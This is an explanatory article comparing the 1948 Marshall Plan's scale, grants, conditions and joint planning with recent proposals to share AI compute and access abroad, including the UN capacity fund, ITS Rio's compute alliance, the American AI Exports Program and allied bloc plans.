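# Proposals for an AI "Marshall Plan" for allies and the Global South

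## What the 1948 Marshall Plan did, and how unevenly AI capacity is spread

An AI "Marshall Plan" is a proposed programme in which rich countries, usually led by the United States, would supply other countries with the computing power, infrastructure, skills and money they need to build or use artificial intelligence. The name comes from the European Recovery Program, the American programme that financed Western Europe's recovery between 1948 and 1952. Since 2024 politicians, companies, columnists and think tanks have used the name, some to argue for a US-led bloc against China and others for narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries.

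The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018) lists earlier calls for Marshall Plans for Eastern Europe, the environment, South Africa, refugees and the countries hit by Ebola. Most of the people making these calls wanted the success or scale of the original and paid little attention to how it worked. Those details matter here because without them almost any large international programme can be called a Marshall Plan.

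### Size, length and cost

George Marshall, the US Secretary of State, suggested the plan in a speech at Harvard on 5 June 1947. Industrial production in much of Europe had returned to prewar levels, but European countries had paid for that recovery by running down stocks and foreign assets. They no longer earned enough dollars to buy the American food, fuel and machinery they needed, a shortfall economists called the dollar gap. US officials also feared that hardship would bring communist parties to power in France and Italy.

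Congress passed the Marshall Plan in April 1948. According to the Congressional Research Service, sixteen countries had received about $13.3 billion by June 1952. Britain took $3.2 billion, France $2.7 billion, Italy $1.5 billion, West Germany $1.4 billion and the Netherlands $1.1 billion, while Iceland got $29 million. Other estimates of the total run from $10.3 billion to $13.6 billion, depending on the end date and which related schemes they include. The American Interest (2018), a policy magazine, divides the $13.3 billion into $11.8 billion of grants and $1.5 billion of loans. American officials kept the loans small because Europeans would have had to repay them in dollars, which would have worsened the dollar shortage that the aid was supposed to relieve.

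The Marshall Plan cost about 1.1% of US GDP, based on $13.3 billion against total output of roughly $1,194 billion for 1948 to 1951 in the Federal Reserve's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Total, Transactions*. The money available fell from about 1.8% of GDP at an annual rate in the first fifteen months to about 0.7% in the year to June 1951. The first year's $4 billion equalled some 13% of all federal outlays.

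Later writers usually adjust the total for inflation, which gives $143 billion in 2017 dollars. That figure understates the effort, because the American economy has grown far more than prices have. The same 1.1% share of US GDP in 2024 would be more than $320 billion for each year of the programme.

### How the aid moved

If a French mill needed American cotton, the French government first included the import in a yearly programme. It submitted the programme to the Organization for European Economic Cooperation (OEEC), a body run by the recipient countries. The OEEC recommended how to divide the available aid among its members, and the Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA), the agency Congress had created to run the plan, made the decision. The mill then ordered its cotton through ordinary trade channels, and American aid covered the dollar price.

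The mill still paid for the cotton in francs. For every dollar of grant aid, the French government had to place a dollar's worth of francs in a special account, the "counterpart fund". It could spend that money in France on purposes the ECA approved. Each grant therefore paid for an import that France could not otherwise afford and provided francs of equal value for domestic projects or the public finances.

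By the end of 1951 the counterpart funds had taken in the equivalent of about $8.6 billion. Governments earmarked roughly $4.8 billion of this for investment, with the largest share, 39%, going to utilities, transport and communications. They used another $2 billion to pay down public debt. Britain put 97% of its fund into debt reduction, according to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts in *The Marshall Plan* (2011), whereas France, Italy and West Germany spent most of theirs on production.

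The mix of goods also changed. Food, feed, fertiliser and fuel fell from about half of shipments in early 1948 to 27% in 1949, while raw materials and machinery rose from a fifth to about half. The plan was generous, but it also benefited American business. Europeans spent an estimated 70% of their ECA dollars in the United States, and the U.S. Congress' *Foreign Assistance Act of 1948* required at least half the tonnage bought there to travel on American ships where these were available at market rates.

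### Conditions and joint planning

Each recipient had to sign an agreement with the United States before it could receive aid. The Act required it to promise to stabilise its currency, move towards a balanced budget, lower trade barriers and publish quarterly accounts of how it used the assistance. It also had to agree to help the United States obtain raw materials that were scarce in the United States. One clause resembled an early export control. It told the head of the Economic Cooperation Administration to refuse, as far as practicable, to supply goods that a recipient would turn into products for non-participating European countries, if the United States would have denied those products an export licence on security grounds. The same official had to stop aid to any country that broke its agreement, unless another remedy would work better.

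American officials used these powers sparingly. They threatened Italy with a loss of aid and in April 1950 withheld money from Greece. But they wanted moderate governments to survive in France and Italy, so they released counterpart money there without getting much say over domestic policy, as Crafts notes. They also made no serious attempt to talk Britain out of nationalising its industries.

Marshall had insisted that the Europeans take the initiative. Sixteen governments met in Paris in July 1947 and by September had produced a four-year programme that asked for $19 billion in American aid. The Soviet Union could have joined but refused, and pressed its satellites to refuse too, objecting that participants would have to reveal their national economic plans. The State Department worried that the draft would amount to a shopping list, and accepted the programme only after the governments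 had committed themselves to production targets, financial stability, lower trade barriers and a permanent coordinating body, which became the OEEC. Its members argued over the money, which shrank every year, but they agreed on a formula for dividing it and pressed one another to remove import quotas.

The programme was due to end on 30 June 1952, and Congress voted its funding one year at a time. Its legal aim was to make recipients independent of "extraordinary outside economic assistance" by then. The Korean War cut the programme short. From September 1950 the ECA steered a growing share of the aid towards rearmament, and by the end of 1951 a new Mutual Security Agency was taking over its work.

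### How much did the aid matter?

By the end of 1951, Western Europe's industrial production was 35% above its 1938 level, beating the target of 30%, though farm output missed its target. Early histories gave the Marshall Plan most of the credit for this recovery. In 1984 the historian Alan Milward disagreed, arguing that the aid did little for growth and that the United States was unable to rebuild Europe the way it wanted.

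Crafts sets out the arithmetic behind the first half of Milward's case. Aid averaged about 2% of the recipients' GDP. If every dollar had gone into extra investment, the investment share of GDP would have risen by 2 percentage points. Because the capital stock was worth about twice annual output, this would have raised annual capital growth by 1 point. Economists conventionally assume that 1% more capital yields about 0.35% more output, so the aid could have added at most about 0.35 points to annual growth. Barry Eichengreen and Marc Uzan reached nearly the same figure, 0.3 points, in a 1992 statistical study.

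On the other side, the Congressional Research Service points out that Europe kept investment at 20% of output in these years, a third above the prewar rate, even though it had almost no savings of its own. This shows that the money was useful in 1948, but not that growth would have stalled without it.

In 1993, J. Bradford DeLong and Eichengreen largely accepted that the plan's direct effect was small and argued that its importance lay in the policies that came with it. They argued that the aid's conditions and American leverage pushed governments towards stable money, freer markets and a bargain in which workers accepted wage restraint and firms invested. Eichengreen and Alessandra Casella also explained how aid could help end inflation. When rival groups each refuse to bear the cost of balancing the budget, inflation continues until one gives way. Aid lowers the cost to whichever side concedes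 first, so they settle sooner. Casella and Eichengreen thought this had happened in France and Italy, which Crafts finds plausible but hard to prove.

The best evidence for an indirect effect concerns trade. In 1950 the recipients used American money to set up the European Payments Union, which let a country use its surplus with one neighbour to settle a deficit with another. By 1958 trade within Europe was 2.3 times its 1950 level, and the Union seems to have caused a good part of the increase. But most countries would probably have opened their trade a few years later anyway, as Spain eventually did even though the plan left it out.

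The disagreement therefore depends on what European governments would have done without American pressure, which nobody can observe. Crafts concludes that the direct effects were positive but modest and that the indirect ones may have been larger. That seems about right. The skills programme, which brought over 6,000 Europeans to study American production methods by the end of 1951, is even harder to judge. Its founder later reported productivity gains of 25 to 50% in participating firms, but nobody had used control groups, and a study of British industries found no effect.

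### A yardstick for later proposals

Five features of the original can serve to judge the programmes that borrow its name.

1. Public grants. The donor's taxpayers pay, and most of the money never has to come back. Loans, export credits and commercial sales fall short of this. A requirement to buy the donor's goods does not, since the original had some of those.
2. Large scale. The donor gives something like 1% of its GDP a year.
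3. A fixed term. The programme has an end date, and by then recipients should be able to manage without it.
4. Joint planning by recipients. They draw up the programme together and have a say in who gets what.
5. Conditions. Recipients accept written terms, and the donor can stop the aid if they break them.

If the historians are right about the direct effect of the aid, the Marshall Plan's scale may have contributed least by itself, although it is the feature people cite most often. Joint planning and the conditions attached to the aid are more likely to have produced lasting results, though the evidence for this is weaker than one would like.

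The yardstick leaves out a country's ability to put aid to use, which economists call absorptive capacity and which no donor could supply. Western Europe already had engineers, working institutions and a long industrial history, and chiefly lacked capital. Crafts reckons that its governments would have scored far better on rule of law and control of corruption than the average developing country does today. Absorptive capacity for AI varies enormously between countries.

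### What AI capacity consists of, and who has it

The scarcest part of AI capacity is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes mostly from specialised chips, many of them graphics processing units (GPUs), installed by the thousand in data centres. Chips and data centres form the bottom of what the industry calls the AI stack. Above them are cloud services, through which customers rent computing power over the internet, then the models, and then the applications people use. Every layer needs electricity and skilled people. A country without data centres can still rent compute abroad or use a foreign company's model, but only as long as the supplier and its government allow it.

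Analysts compare chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", after a widely used processor from the American firm Nvidia. The world had more than 15 million of these in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and they needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice the consumption of New York City. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs nearly 70 megawatts of continuous power, which would be a serious demand on a weak grid. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a later total of 17.1 million and estimates that capacity has more than tripled every year since 2022.

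According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the United States accounted for about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in May 2025, and China for 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which used to rank high in scientific supercomputing, had become marginal. The Japanese bank MUFG puts the European Union's share at under 5% in *The AI Weekly* (February 2026), using estimates for 2025 and 2026 that draw on Epoch AI's data.

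MUFG's estimates leave about 5% for everyone else. Africa and Latin America together must hold less than that, because the 5% also includes Japan, India, Britain and the Gulf states. Five percent of Stanford HAI's total would be about 850,000 H100-equivalents for more than 160 countries. This is only a rough ceiling, since the two sources measure slightly different things.

Other measures point the same way:

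| Measure | Date | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 2026 report | 5,427 in the United States, over ten times as many as in any other country | Stanford HAI |
| Ownership of AI compute | End of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71%, up from 63% in early 2024 | Epoch AI |

Training is even more concentrated. The United States and China account for nearly all the compute behind frontier models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, with data to August 2026. But even these leaders depend on a Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes almost every advanced AI chip.

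The gap may not close by itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share of AI compute, measured by power demand, at around 11%. It assumes that in 2031 China will have about 15%, Europe 5% and all other countries outside the United States 11%, leaving the United States with nearly 70%. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, considers the American lead more fragile, because grid capacity, permits and political opposition are slowing construction in the United States while the Gulf states try to attract developers with energy and capital.

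Private ownership of AI computing capacity puts a donor government in a very different position from that of the US in 1948. By Carnegie's figures, the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP. That is nearly double the Marshall Plan's average annual share. The money comes from shareholders and lenders and is invested for a return. A government that wanted to give compute away on the Marshall Plan's terms would first have to buy it from these companies or build its own.

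## 2024 to August 2025: the first proposals

Most of the early proposals for sending AI resources abroad came from AI companies, the United Nations and a Brazilian think tank, and they did not mention the Marshall Plan. American commentators began using the name in the summer of 2025.

### Why share AI, and in what form?

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines benefit sharing as efforts to widen and speed up international access to what AI produces. It identifies three motives behind calls for benefit sharing.

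- Growth. AI could raise output and improve public services in poor countries, but people without computers or a reliable internet connection may see little of this.
- Self-determination. A country that runs its economy on foreign AI has little say in how that AI develops.
- Geopolitics. Countries that host leading AI companies can use access to win partners and markets, or to persuade others to accept safety rules.

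These motives can conflict, because a donor with strategic aims wants leverage over the recipient, while a recipient that seeks self-determination wants to escape it. Dennis and colleagues note that the same pressure can therefore look like a benefit to one side and coercion to the other.

The paper also distinguishes three things a donor can share. A donor can provide resources, such as compute, data and training know-how. It can give access to finished AI systems, either through applications and paid connections to a model the supplier hosts or by publishing a model for anyone to download. Or it can give money, such as a share of company profits or tax revenue. The Marshall Plan worked through money, whereas most of the AI proposals involve resources or access.

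### An alliance of democracies

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. The essay describes a world that has dealt with AI's risks and uses the technology well, and it proposes an "entente" of democracies. The members would secure their chip supply, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use the AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to a widening circle of countries in exchange for support for the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei hoped that even the adversaries would eventually prefer this offer to further competition.

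Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. Under that programme, the United States supplied research reactors, nuclear fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully. Atoms for Peace is in some ways a better model for AI than the Marshall Plan, because it shared a technology that could also produce weapons, and the donor cared a great deal about what recipients did with it. But Amodei gave the entente no budget and no list of recipients, so it is more a foreign policy strategy than an aid programme. A critic in Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, rejected the strategy, objecting that it divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies.

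OpenAI proposed its own alliance on 13 November 2024. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Proposes US-Led Global Alliance to Build AI Infrastructure*, which relies on a Bloomberg report, the alliance would begin with the United States and its neighbours and later include American allies around the world. Members would cooperate on the talent, financing and supply chains that AI needs, to compete better with China.

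OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), published in June, describes OpenAI for Countries, a scheme to help foreign governments build data centres in their own countries and provide their citizens with a customised ChatGPT. OpenAI would run the scheme in coordination with the US government, and one stated aim is for AI around the world to be built on American rather than Chinese technology. OpenAI does not specify in the paper who would pay for the data centres. Most of the paper's other ideas concern the United States. Its clearest case of benefit sharing is a proposal for trusts that would give American communities near the company's data centres a share of the profits, on the model of the fund that pays Alaskans from oil revenue.

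### The Marshall Plan by name

On 25 June 2025 the news site Axios published *An AI Marshall Plan*, a column by its co-founders, VandeHei and Allen (2025). Its foreign proposal is a "super-alliance" of the United States, Canada, Europe, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, much of the Middle East and parts of Africa and South America. Members would follow American AI rules and strengthen the supply of rare earths and other inputs. In return they would get a place in the bloc, but the column does not discuss how that would benefit them. Despite its title, it proposes no transfer of money or compute to other countries.

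The column's "domestic Marshall Plan" would cover the chips, energy and infrastructure that AI requires in the United States, along with job training and closer work between the federal government, states and schools. VandeHei and Allen quote a colleague who wants social programmes and "international aid efforts", but they don't discuss the aid further. In effect, they use "Marshall Plan" to mean any large national effort.

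Mark Kennedy comes much closer to the original idea. He directs the Development Research Institute at New York University, and Kennedy (2025), in *Two Gaps America Must Close to Win the AI Race*, responded to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. He thought the plan lacked a strategy for competing with China in developing countries, where Chinese firms were already supplying networks and data centres through the Digital Silk Road. Once a country adopts Chinese standards for surveillance and censorship, he argued, they will be very hard to reverse. His "Digital Marshall Plan for AI" has five parts:

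1. finance secure, AI-ready infrastructure in partner countries;
2. train foreign students and workers at American universities and companies;
3. apply AI to health care, farming, climate resilience and logistics;
4. offer AI tools that protect privacy and free expression;
5. support local languages and cultures.

Kennedy would use public–private partnerships and two federal agencies for the first part. The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) lends to, insures and invests in projects in developing countries. The Export-Import Bank (Ex-Im Bank) helps foreign buyers pay for American goods. Both generally expect their money back, so their financing differs from the Marshall Plan's grants. Kennedy says his plan "is not charity", which is fair because it would mostly consist of export and development finance. He gives no budget or end date.

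In these months, few if any serving politicians, in the United States or elsewhere, seem to have called for a Marshall Plan to send AI resources abroad (Kennedy had left Congress in 2007). One reason may be that the United States was closing its aid agency, USAID, that summer. The Axios column mentions Senator Mark Warner and Governor Josh Shapiro approvingly, but for their positions on chip controls, training and data centres at home.

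### The United Nations fund

The UN's proposal is the most detailed. In September 2024 the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". According to Inquirer's *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech*, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist on the body, warned of a repeat of climate change, where in her view rich countries had acted for themselves and left the Global South unable to respond.

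Member states were more cautious in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted that month. In the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, they asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options".

He delivered the options in July 2025. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unstable electricity, poor connections, hardly any AI specialists and usually no national AI strategy. Tier 1 countries have some basic computing in universities or government offices and run pilot projects in fields such as health. Tier 4 countries build leading models. The fund would mainly help countries move from tier 0 to tier 1, with $1 billion to $3 billion for a first group over two to four years.

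Each recipient would get what the UN calls a minimum irreducible capacity: trained people, a little local compute supplemented by cloud services, data sets, ready-made models to adapt, and a national strategy. Most recipients would come from the 92 member states that are least developed, landlocked or small islands. An equal split among all 92 would give each between $11 million and $33 million. Even the full $3 billion is less than 1% of what the United States would spend in one year if it matched the Marshall Plan's share of GDP today.

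Governments and philanthropies would provide the core funding. The UN also suggests that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions. The UN cites as a precedent an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but that took almost twenty years, and the charge was mandatory for passengers.

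The fund would resemble the Marshall Plan more in its terms than in its size. Countries would draw up their own plans. Representatives of recipients would sit on a steering committee with donors and UN agencies, and independent experts would review the investments. The fund could release money as a country reached agreed milestones, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. It could close once it had met its goals.

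In February 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told a summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion, the top of the earlier range. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) quotes him as saying this was less than 1% of "the annual revenue of a single tech company". Nobody appears to have pledged money publicly since. When governments met in Geneva in July for the first UN dialogue on AI governance, Guterres described public support for AI capacity in developing countries as "a rounding error" next to private investment. But he also announced that more than twenty countries had backed a UN-supported network of AI training centres, according to Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

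Centres from China, Senegal and India, among others, had prepared this network, which began work on 5 July. Its members will develop courses, promote open computing and data, and exchange research, according to *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), a Chinese-language notice from Fudan University, a founding member. These activities cover part of the fund's work on skills, but not its grants. The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, was still asking the Geneva meeting for money to back commitments that governments had already made.

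The fund's prospects are poor. Guterres warned in January 2026 that the UN itself risked "imminent financial collapse" because members were not paying their dues, and rich countries have cut development aid sharply (Franczak and Abrar, *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), and the fund will then lose its most prominent advocate.

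UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body, suggests a shared computing facility, which is an alternative to a fund that equips each country separately. The model is CERN, the European laboratory whose members jointly pay for particle accelerators. Countries with weak grids could then use advanced machines without powering and maintaining them at home.

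### A vaccine alliance for chips

ITS Rio, the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, wants poorer countries to buy compute together. The idea came from a researchers' meeting in Bellagio, Italy, in the summer of 2024, and ITS Rio's *Against the Risk of Monopoly, a Global Partnership* (2024) credits it to Nathaniel Heller, a participant. A 1999 meeting in the same town had led to Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for low-income countries. Gavi pools demand from many countries, which gives manufacturers a large, predictable market and buyers lower prices. The 2024 group proposed doing the same for AI chips and installing them in national and regional centres.

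ITS Rio's undated draft *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power* proposes an alliance with a common fund, to which governments, companies and philanthropies would contribute. The draft must date from between September 2024 and February 2025, since it cites the UN advisory body's final report and proposes a launch at the Paris AI summit that February. The alliance could also issue "compute bonds", modelled on the bonds that help fund Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Donor governments make legally binding pledges to pay over ten to twenty years, the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, and Gavi can spend the proceeds at once. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years of use. Countries receiving support from the compute alliance would pay a growing part of the cost as their economies grew. Rich and poor countries, companies and civil society would all have seats on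 its governing board.

Fabro Steibel, who directs ITS Rio, presented the plan in June 2025 at a session recorded in the Internet Governance Forum's *Bridging the Compute Divide* (2025). He said that Brazil had 0.2% of the world's computing power, and that access mattered, not whether each country owned its machines. According to Digital Watch's *Bridging the Compute Divide* (2025), Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI replied that unequal access was only part of the problem, because everyone needed more compute. The organisers hoped the discussion would feed into a prototype, according to the Forum's programme, so the alliance did not yet exist.

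Her reply points to a weakness in the comparison with vaccines. Gavi has bargaining power because, by Steibel's figure, it buys more than a third of the vaccines sold in the world each year. A $3 billion compute pool would be less than half a percent of what the largest American technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026, and a chipmaker with more orders than it can fill has little reason to offer such a buyer a discount. Chips also age quickly, so the alliance would have to keep buying. Steibel himself asked whether compute was the same as vaccines and answered, "Some yes, some no."

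### How they compare with the original

| Proposal | Public grants | Scale | Fixed term | Joint planning by recipients | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's entente | Unspecified | Unspecified | None | None | Support for the coalition's strategy |
| OpenAI for Countries | Unspecified | Unspecified | None | None; separate deals with each country | Coordination with the US government |
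| VandeHei and Allen | No transfer | No transfer | None | None | Members follow American AI rules |
| Kennedy | Mostly loans, insurance and investment | Unspecified | None | None | Unspecified |
| United Nations fund | Yes, from voluntary donors | $1–3 billion in total | Yes | Seats on the committee, own national plans | Payment on reaching milestones |
| ITS Rio | Partly; recipients pay a rising share | Unspecified | Support shrinks as incomes rise | Seats on the board | An ethical framework for using the compute |

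The bloc-building plans share the Marshall Plan's strategic purpose but omit most of its mechanisms. The UN fund has many of those mechanisms, but it is tiny and has no committed donor. None of the plans gives recipients a role in dividing the aid like the one the OEEC had.

### The dangers of sharing

Dennis and colleagues list reasons benefit sharing might fail or do harm. It could be redundant, since companies already offer their chatbots in most countries. Leading states might block it, and their export controls on chips already restrict what others can buy. Benefit sharing could also spread dangerous capabilities, or speed up competition in a way that makes developers less careful.

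The danger depends on what the donor shares. A recipient of chips can train or run almost anything on them unless the donor keeps some control. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A supplier that keeps the model on its own computers can refuse harmful requests and close accounts, but it can also cut off a government in a dispute. Money carries the least direct danger, but it gives a donor with strategic aims less control.

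Atoms for Peace shows the risk of sharing technology that also has military uses. India had promised to use a Canadian-supplied research reactor and American heavy water only for peaceful purposes, but its first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from that reactor. The UN's small grants for cloud services and training raise few such worries. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with similar work, such as basic digital infrastructure and applications for development. The problem is much harder for Amodei's entente, which would offer countries the benefits of the most powerful systems.

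### Europe in 1948 already had factories

The main objection to the analogy is that the Marshall Plan helped Europe rebuild an industrial base it already had. A tier 0 country has no such base in computing, few engineers and often no reliable electricity, so money for chips might buy equipment that sits unused.

The UN's fund would start by paying for skills, planning and small amounts of compute, much of it rented, rather than large data centres, in the hope that countries could later attract loans and private investment for the rest. This is a reasonable answer, but it describes ordinary development aid, which takes decades and often disappoints, and two to four years seems optimistic for a country without reliable power. Kennedy argues instead that developing countries are choosing their suppliers now, which is a reason for the United States to hurry but does not improve the recipients'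 ability to use what they get.

Allies such as Canada, Japan and most of Europe could absorb a great deal of compute, but they are rich enough to pay for it. The countries most like Western Europe in 1948 are probably those with universities, engineers and working institutions but too little capital and too few chips. Brazil, which in 2024 announced a four-year national AI plan worth 23 billion reais, is a good example. ITS Rio designed its alliance with such countries in mind. The UN fund would do little for them, because it reserves its grants for the lowest tiers and offers countries in tiers 2 and 3 mainly coordination and help in kind.

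## July 2025 to late 2026: US export programmes and plans for an allied bloc

In *The Other AI Race*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in July 2025, Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) argued that US policy had concentrated on keeping chips from China and on a few rich Gulf states. It had neglected a much larger group of developing countries, where Chinese companies could win customers on price. In Southeast Asia, for example, Chinese cloud providers typically charge 20 to 40% less than American ones. Lu and Winter-Levy thought the first supplier would be hard to replace, because switching takes new infrastructure, software and staff. They wanted Washington to court Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

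Lu and Winter-Levy wanted Washington to help American companies sell cloud services and models, linked to a service the buyer's government needs, such as health or education. In return, the buyer would align its export controls with American ones, meet security standards for data centres and remove Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems. Congress would let the DFC lend more, and the Ex-Im Bank would offer cheaper loans for data centres. They accepted that Brazil and Indonesia would go on dealing with China. If Washington insisted that partners stop doing so, it might have to settle for small ones such as Costa Rica or Uruguay.

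This plan keeps the Marshall Plan's conditions but offers loans instead of grants. It also favours cloud services, partly because the supplier can restrict them later, which customers are unlikely to want.

### How the American AI Exports Program works

President Trump's AI Action Plan, published the same month, also aimed to spread American AI abroad, and an executive order set up the American AI Exports Program to do this. The Commerce Department set out the detailed rules in a call for proposals in April 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

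Companies first form a consortium. The lead company must be American and cannot be the subsidiary of a foreign one. The consortium then assembles a package with five layers:

1. chips, servers, networking and cloud services;
2. systems for preparing and labelling data;
3. AI models;
4. security for the models and systems;
5. applications for a field such as health care, farming or government administration.

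The consortium must name at least one target country or region, describe the foreign competition there and explain how the package would serve American interests. It does not need to have a buyer already. If the Commerce Secretary finds the package in the national interest, it goes on a menu that American officials show to foreign governments and companies, who can buy all five layers or only some.

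Foreign companies can join, within limits. At least 51% of the hardware's value should come from manufacturing in the United States. That could be difficult while TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan, though Commerce can make exceptions. Americans must own most of the company that develops the AI model, unless anyone can download the model and an American company deploys it. In exceptional cases, a foreign "national champion" can supply the model or the largest share of the hardware, but only in its home country. A French developer could therefore offer its closed model through an American package in France but not in Kenya. Companies from China and other "countries of concern" cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners.

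A place on the menu can bring official lobbying, faster review of export licences and priority referral to the agencies that finance exports. A group chaired by the Secretary of State coordinates the financing, according to the International Trade Administration (2025), the Commerce Department agency that manages the programme. Companies can ask for loans, guarantees, political risk insurance, investment, technical help and feasibility studies. Commerce promises none of this, and the rules offer buyers no grants.

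Consortia may also describe how they would train local workers or supply electricity, but the rules do not require it. Both matters would need to be settled first in a country with a weak grid and few engineers.

### Many packages, no announced sales

The programme started slowly after its launch in October 2025. In Axios' *Trump's AI exports program stumbles out of the gate* (2025), an industry source called the rollout "extremely underwhelming" and a lobbyist complained that the administration was leaving too much for companies to work out. Companies had still submitted 78 applications when the first round closed on 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) that this was three times what officials had expected,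 and that some officials worried about having too few staff.

On 16 November Commerce named the first 33 consortia. By then the administration had changed "AI" in the programme's name to "SI", for "super intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one package, in which the software company Salesforce would provide its cloud platform on American infrastructure, data management tools, and AI agents that run on its own models or other companies'. Microsoft and IBM also lead consortia. Only 19 companies lead the 33 consortia, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). A second route opened on 30 November for companies that already have a particular deal in view. These companies need to supply only the layers that the deal requires.

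Commerce does not appear to have announced any sales through the programme so far. A large chip deal with Qatar on 23 November seems to be separate. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, worth tens of billions of dollars, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). A third would go to Qatar's national AI company and the rest to data centres that American companies run in Qatar. The deal sets security rules on who can enter the sites, who can use the chips remotely and who the customers are.

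The number is large for a country of about three million people. It is more than a third of the rough ceiling of 850,000 H100-equivalents for all countries outside the United States, China and the EU in 2026, and each of the newest chips has more computing power than an H100. But Qatar can easily afford chips, so the deal is ordinary trade under a security agreement.

Critics doubt that companies need the programme. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from a Berlin think tank, notes that American companies' existing sales channels seem to work well, and that the government might claim credit for deals that would have happened anyway. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) object that Commerce lets applicants choose the markets, and that companies get little guidance on how officials will judge proposals or what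 foreign buyers want. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had advised Commerce to concentrate on "swing markets", where private companies might invest less than American strategic interests called for.

Winter-Levy and Tawil concede that choosing better markets would be hard. The deals that most need government help are also the most likely to become expensive projects that few people use, and the countries where China competes seriously want to keep both China and the US as suppliers. They suggest that in a few important cases US officials should ask a foreign government what it needs, write a specification from the answer and invite American companies to bid. The foreign government would choose the winner, and US agencies would then help finance it. This is a little closer to the import programmes of 1948, but each country would still negotiate alone.

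### Pax Silica and the minerals deals

While the exports programme promotes sales of American AI, Pax Silica aims to secure the chips, minerals and other supplies that AI depends on. By July 2026, 24 governments had joined its declaration, according to *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026). They agreed to cooperate on secure supply chains and to look for ways to build parts of the AI stack together. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, apparently as part of Pax Silica, according to *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (PYMNTS, 2026). Pax Silica does not seem to have a common fund.

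By July the United States had also signed more than 28 agreements on critical minerals, which American officials hope will reduce dependence on China. The 1948 Act had a similar clause on scarce raw materials, but its recipients also got large grants as part of the deal.

Supporters see exports and supply chains as parts of a single strategy. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that American standards will spread with American technology and that production at home creates jobs. That is a good case for an export policy, but it gives other countries no particular reason to prefer American suppliers.

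### Carnegie's coalition of hosts

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes that democracies outside the United States host more of the world's AI data centres. American companies could then get around shortages of power and permits at home, and the hosts would gain tax revenue, nearby computing capacity and some influence over how AI develops. Several allies had little to build on, and Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major AI computing site publicly known to be in operation.

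To find out what attracts investors, Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. The model estimates the site's revenue over twelve years, subtracts the costs of building, equipment, electricity, staff and tax, and gives later income less weight than earlier income. By this measure, an American site is worth about $10 billion. They then changed one condition at a time.

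| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| It opens one year late | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| It opens three months late | $178 million |
| A 20% tariff applies to servers, with 60% passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

Delay is expensive because it postpones the nearly $200 million a month that a full site earns, while money already spent on construction earns nothing. Electricity costs matter less, at under 5% of revenue in the model's main scenario.

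The ranking therefore depends largely on how quickly a site can start running. This takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, which rank first, second and last. The United States would fall to fifth if its projects took a year longer, and India would rise from fifth to second if its projects took a year less.

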